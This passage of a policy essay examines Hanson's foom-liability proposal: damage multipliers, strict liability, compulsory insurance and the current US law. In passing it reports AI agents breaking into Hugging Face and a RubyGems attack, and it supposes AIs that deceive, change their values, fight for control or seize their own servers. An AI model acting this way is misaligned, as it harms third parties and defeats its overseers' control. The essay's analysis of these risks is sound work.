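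This argument holds before an accident, when the owner doesn't know whether the public will find out, but not afterwards, when the owner can try to hide it. For the $10 million accident with four conditions, an owner would owe $176 million at F = 2. An owner with a 75 percent chance of keeping the accident secret would expect to save $132 million by trying. At F = 3, the expected saving is $668 million. A higher multiplier therefore gives owners more reason both to prevent accidents and to hide them.

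Another commenter preferred Hanson's older idea of fine-insured bounties, under which whoever proves an offence collects a reward from a fine that the offender's insurer must pay. Someone else suggested that an employee could bet against the company and then leak the information, and the commenters welcomed this. An employee of a listed company would risk prosecution for insider trading, so a legal reward for informants seems more practical. The reward could be large, since even 10 percent of $176 million is more than most engineers will ever earn. But if a near miss had no victim, there would still be no damages to share with the informant.

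Informants can only report what somebody has noticed. Winter reports that independent researchers discovered the RubyGems attack months after it happened. That doesn't show that OpenAI hid it, since a company can fail to notice what its agents have done. Detection may also get harder. The UK AI Security Institute, drawing on its own tests, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

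Some companies may prefer not to investigate the risks of their AI systems. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that such investigations create evidence plaintiffs can use to prove what caused their injuries and what the developer knew. Strict liability makes this problem worse in one respect. A developer might choose a riskier way to release a model because victims will find it harder to trace the harm. Under a negligence standard, that choice may look careless to a jury, a worry the developer doesn't have under strict liability.

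Hanson's formula could strengthen this effect. If an owner's logs prove that an AI deceived someone, changed its values and fought for control, the formula multiplies the damages by eight at F = 2. An owner that keeps no logs risks a finding of negligent monitoring, which only doubles the damages. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to discover and disclose a harmful incident. In this example, keeping logs would be cheaper only if the extra penalty multiplied the bill for an owner without logs by more than four, or by more still if the owner thought it could avoid being sued.

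Very high penalties could also encourage risk-taking. A company that expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit has little left to lose, and Ramakrishnan warns that it may take further risks before the judgment in the hope of earning enough to survive. For an AI developer, the obvious gamble would be to race faster towards superhuman AI. A near miss could then make foom more likely while the case lasted, unless the company had enough insurance to survive losing it.

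## Could courts and insurers make it work, and would it beat a pause?

American courts could not apply foom liability as the law stands. They can already award compensation for a near miss, and a bold judge might hold an AI developer strictly liable, but Hanson's multiplier and insurance requirement would almost certainly need a statute. These limits matter because the federal government is relying on existing law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think current liability law would work better than new rules. Eastland also notes that few precedents establish who pays for damage caused by a rogue agent, or how careful its developer has to be.

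### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

Negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan. A victim must therefore show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, but most of the evidence is inside the developer's own labs. The Future of Life Institute (2026) calls this an impossible burden.

Strict liability would remove the burden of proving negligence. Hanson justified it on the grounds of unfamiliarity, but the legal doctrine depends on danger. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes abnormally dangerous activities as unusual ones that create a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Blasting with dynamite qualifies because it will sometimes crack a neighbour's wall even if the blaster does everything right.

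Frontier AI meets some parts of this test more easily than others. Using AI is now ordinary, but training the most capable models is unusual because only a handful of companies do it. The part about care also looks easy to meet. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. If that is right, no amount of care would remove the risk.

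Showing that the risk is high is harder. Judges know what dynamite does, but experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A judge who thought foom as unlikely as Hanson does might decline to call AI abnormally dangerous, unless the size of the harm made up for the low probability. Hanson wanted a policy that didn't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, but under this doctrine the first lawsuit would begin with an argument about how large the risk is. A legislature could avoid that argument by settling the question itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, declares the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous.

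Ramakrishnan prefers to keep the negligence standard and reform it. One reform would let a jury find a developer negligent from the model's misbehaviour alone, without expert evidence about what the developer did wrong. This would give victims much of what strict liability offers, although a developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful.

The other repair addresses a gap in Hanson's scheme. Suppose a company carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. Ramakrishnan says the company would owe nothing under existing negligence law, which rarely recognises a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. Deception and theft are two of Hanson's eight conditions, but they often cause only financial loss, and his formula applies only to harms the defendant had a duty to avoid. Some of the near misses he most wants to penalise might therefore not count.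 Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things the law would treat as torts or crimes if a person did them.

Some lawmakers would rather treat AI systems as products, whose sellers are already liable for defects. That would suit a faulty chatbot better than foom, because products liability generally doesn't cover harm from models that a developer runs internally or that somebody steals. An AI that improved itself would probably do so inside a lab, before anyone had bought it. OpenAI, for example, was still evaluating its models when they broke into Hugging Face.

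### The multiplier and the Constitution

Most of the money in Hanson's formula is punitive damages, which courts normally award only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness. Weil thinks victims of AI accidents will rarely be able to prove either. Hanson would multiply the damages without requiring any fault.

The Constitution is a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. For the $10 million accident used earlier, with M at $1 million and F at 2, Hanson's formula adds about 8 times the compensation when three conditions are met, 17 times for four and 281 times for all eight. The AI that seizes its own servers and does $1,000 of damage would produce a ratio of about 256,000 to 1. Courts tolerate a higher ratio when the harm is small, but probably not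 one that high.

Weil's version has the same problem. In another version of his drug-trial example, a hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm and collect $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times their compensation. Weil admits that courts resist such multiples, though he says some precedents support them. Trout warns that the approach may violate due process and would require a major change in doctrine across all of tort law.

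Weil believes state courts can drop the requirement of malice or recklessness themselves, but he would prefer legislation. If the change is left to courts, companies won't expect much liability until somebody wins a test case. A statute would also give owners fair warning of the multiplier. But it could not remove the constitutional limit, so a court might still strike down the largest awards, which are meant to deter the worst near misses.

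Some states, including California and New York, also bar insurers from paying punitive damages, on the theory that wrongdoers should bear the punishment themselves. Hanson wants owners to insure against multiplied damages, so a statute would have to override that rule or classify the extra damages as something other than punitive.

### Why a bankrupt company needs an insurer

A reader of Daniel Filan's post explained why damages alone may not restrain a company that can go bankrupt. Suppose a company worth $10 billion is considering a gamble. If it wins, it will be worth $30 billion, and if it loses, it will owe more than it has and be worth nothing. At even odds, the company would be worth $15 billion on average after the gamble, so the shareholders should take it.

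Now suppose the law requires the company to carry $50 billion of insurance, and losing the gamble would use up the whole policy. An insurer would charge at least $25 billion to accept even odds of paying $50 billion, and that premium is more than the company is worth. The company would have to find a safer plan or give up. Weil points out that the requirement also helps when executives are wrongly sure that their system is safe, because they have to convince an insurer too.

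The insurer also stops caring about losses above its policy limit. Weil's 2024 figure for the largest policies, about $10 billion, is less than a tenth of the $125 billion that Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, gives as the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The $10 billion limit also restricts how high legislators could set Hanson's multiplier, F. If the $10 million accident met all eight conditions, the bill would exceed $10 billion once F rose above about 2.3.

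More recent evidence concerns whether insurers will cover AI at all. Wolff (2026), in *Managing AI Risks*, says that most insurers have not excluded AI from their general liability policies, but that they have not yet had many claims. Wolff was speaking in April, before the summer's hacking incidents. Insurers that are willing to cover a few chatbot mistakes under an ordinary policy may be unwilling to cover AI if courts multiply every loss by 128.

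### Can insurers judge the risk?

Required insurance makes AI safer only if insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones. Otherwise it may make AI less safe, because a company that knows somebody else will pay has less reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the benefit outweighs this moral hazard. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research.) He thinks insurance helps most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers. If a product injures its buyers, the company loses business even if nobody sues, but injured bystanders weren't buying from it anyway. Executives also tend to be most overconfident about disasters that have never happened.

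Frontier AI fits this description well. Trout adds that developers are racing for customers and underinvest in safety research whose benefits their rivals would share. But he doesn't expect the insurance market to fix this on its own. He wants a law that makes a few major developers insure against catastrophes specifically, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. He would also forbid a developer from relying on a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Hanson only asks owners to prove that they could pay, which would allow a captive or a large enough bank balance. A rich company could then comply without any outsider looking at its systems.

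Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would learn much from examining their customers. They point to cyberattack insurance, where insurers have tried for more than two decades to make their customers safer and have mostly failed. Companies kept attacks secret, so insurers lacked data. The data they did have went out of date, and a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them and led them to double or triple many premiums. Insurers judged a customer's security largely by questionnaire, since a more intrusive inspection might have sent the customer to a competitor. They based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, which gave companies little reason to spend money on better security.

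Schwarcz and Wolff expect that with AI, too, insurers will help companies avoid liability without making their systems much safer. They make an exception for things like self-driving cars, which crash in public and often enough to produce useful statistics.

These two positions are closer than they look, because Trout also doubts that ordinary competing insurers would be adequate. A single insurer owned by a handful of developers could require proper inspections instead of questionnaires without losing customers to a rival. It would still lack a long record of AI catastrophes to learn from. Near misses might provide some of that data, but only if they happen often enough and companies report them.

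Other proposals address losses too big for any insurer. In his earlier paper, Trout suggested that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts about the risk. The fee can reflect even the risk of extinction because developers pay it in advance, but it depends entirely on the kind of estimate Hanson wanted to avoid. Friedman would make the other frontier AI companies cover whatever a bankrupt one could not pay, which would give them a reason to watch each other.

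### What McCluskey expected

McCluskey first thought foom liability amounted to a near-total ban on advanced AI. After more thought, he endorsed it as a modest improvement on any pause that was likely to happen. He wanted the most ambitious labs everywhere to carry insurance for roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, and he described five ways this might turn out, with probabilities. The probabilities are his guesses from 2023, and all of them assume that countries had already agreed to require strict liability for foom-like accidents.

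| Outcome | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers won't write policies, and the damages people expect courts to award keep rising |
| Leaky ban | 55% | Labs postpone risky training runs for perhaps one to five years, while some startups slip past the rules |
| Intended result | 10% | Development slows by a year or two, and safety research increases |
| Oligopoly | 10% | Only a handful of companies can afford the insurance |
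| Little effect | 20% | Companies pay up or insure themselves, and carry on |

In the outcome McCluskey hoped for, insurers first ask for more than $10 billion to cover even the most reputable labs. A year later one insurer sells a policy for $5 billion, and six months after that several offer policies for $3 billion. These prices only make sense near the top of his range of coverage amounts, since nobody would pay $10 billion for $10 billion of cover. For a $100 billion policy, a $3 billion premium would suggest the insurer saw at most about a 3 percent chance of paying the full amount.

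The table gives a 60 percent chance of some kind of ban, which is awkward for Hanson. Foom liability was supposed to cost little if the risk turned out to be low, but a leaky ban would delay AI by years whether or not AI was dangerous. McCluskey wasn't even sure that a leaky ban would make people safer, since it might leave development to more reckless groups. He gave foom insurance a 5 percent chance of producing an important safety benefit, which he considered a lot given how precarious he thought the situation was.

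The labs have much more money now than they did in 2023. Ramakrishnan describes the leading companies and their partners as spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of AI. A $3 billion premium would not stop companies with budgets that large, so the last two outcomes in the table look more likely than they did then.

### Liability or a pause

A government that pauses AI has to decide which systems are too dangerous and what would make it safe to resume. Weil argues that under liability nobody has to answer such questions in advance, because a jury judges a system after it has failed, when people know more about it. Liability also gives companies a reason to look for new precautions, whereas a regulator can usually only make them adopt known ones. McCluskey adds that an insurer with its own money at stake has better reasons to study the risks than a politician does.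 He also thought liability was less likely than regulation to become a way of protecting established companies.

Some of this advantage disappears once insurance is compulsory. An insurer has to decide before an accident which systems are too risky to cover, and if Schwarcz and Wolff are right, it may know no more than a regulator. If insurers refuse to cover a system, private companies will have imposed a pause on it.

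Critics also say strict liability taxes innovation. Weil answers that it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, but that holds only if damages match the risk. Damages set by Hanson's multiplier may not, especially if everyday AI agents routinely meet two or three of the conditions.

Even accurate damages can discourage useful projects, because companies pay for the harm they do to strangers but can't charge strangers for the benefits. A developer might earn $1 billion from a model that finds security flaws, while people who never pay for it gain $3 billion from safer software and criminals use it to do $2 billion of damage. The world would be $2 billion better off, but a developer that had to pay for all the damage would lose $1 billion, so it would keep the model to itself. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it lets a court take such benefits into account.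 Weil would subsidise the benefits and still charge for the harm, which works if the government knows what to subsidise. Filan expects liability to make it uneconomic to release large models openly, and admits that he doesn't know a principled way to deal with this.

Yudkowsky's qualified support depended on worldwide enforcement, which is hard to imagine. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce one another's tort judgments, but he accepts that it may not be feasible. If insurance is required, McCluskey expects some countries to tolerate insurers that could never pay a large claim. Liability also does little about AI that governments build. Filan notes that American governments can usually be sued only if they consent, and they don't aim to maximise profit anyway.

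A pause needs international cooperation too, and McCluskey thought foom insurance would be only a little harder to implement. Liability with a low multiplier is clearly better for someone who thinks foom is unlikely, because most useful work can continue. If someone instead expects the first serious failure to be irrecoverable, even an imperfectly enforced pause is better, because there may be no earlier incident to hold AI owners liable for.

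### The law in late 2026

No American law on frontier AI resembles Hanson's formula, and the main pending proposals don't appear to either. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. The Future of Life Institute's model bill comes closest to Hanson's strict liability, but it applies only after a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage, so it would not cover most near misses. It has no multiplier and doesn't require insurance. A Rhode Island bill would let people injured by AI sue its developer, but according to BillTrack50, a committee recommended in March that it be held for further study. An Illinois bill from February,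 the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect developers from liability for critical harms if they published safety plans and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. In Congress, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin would treat AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office. Another, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws, which could prevent a state from trying Hanson's idea on its own.
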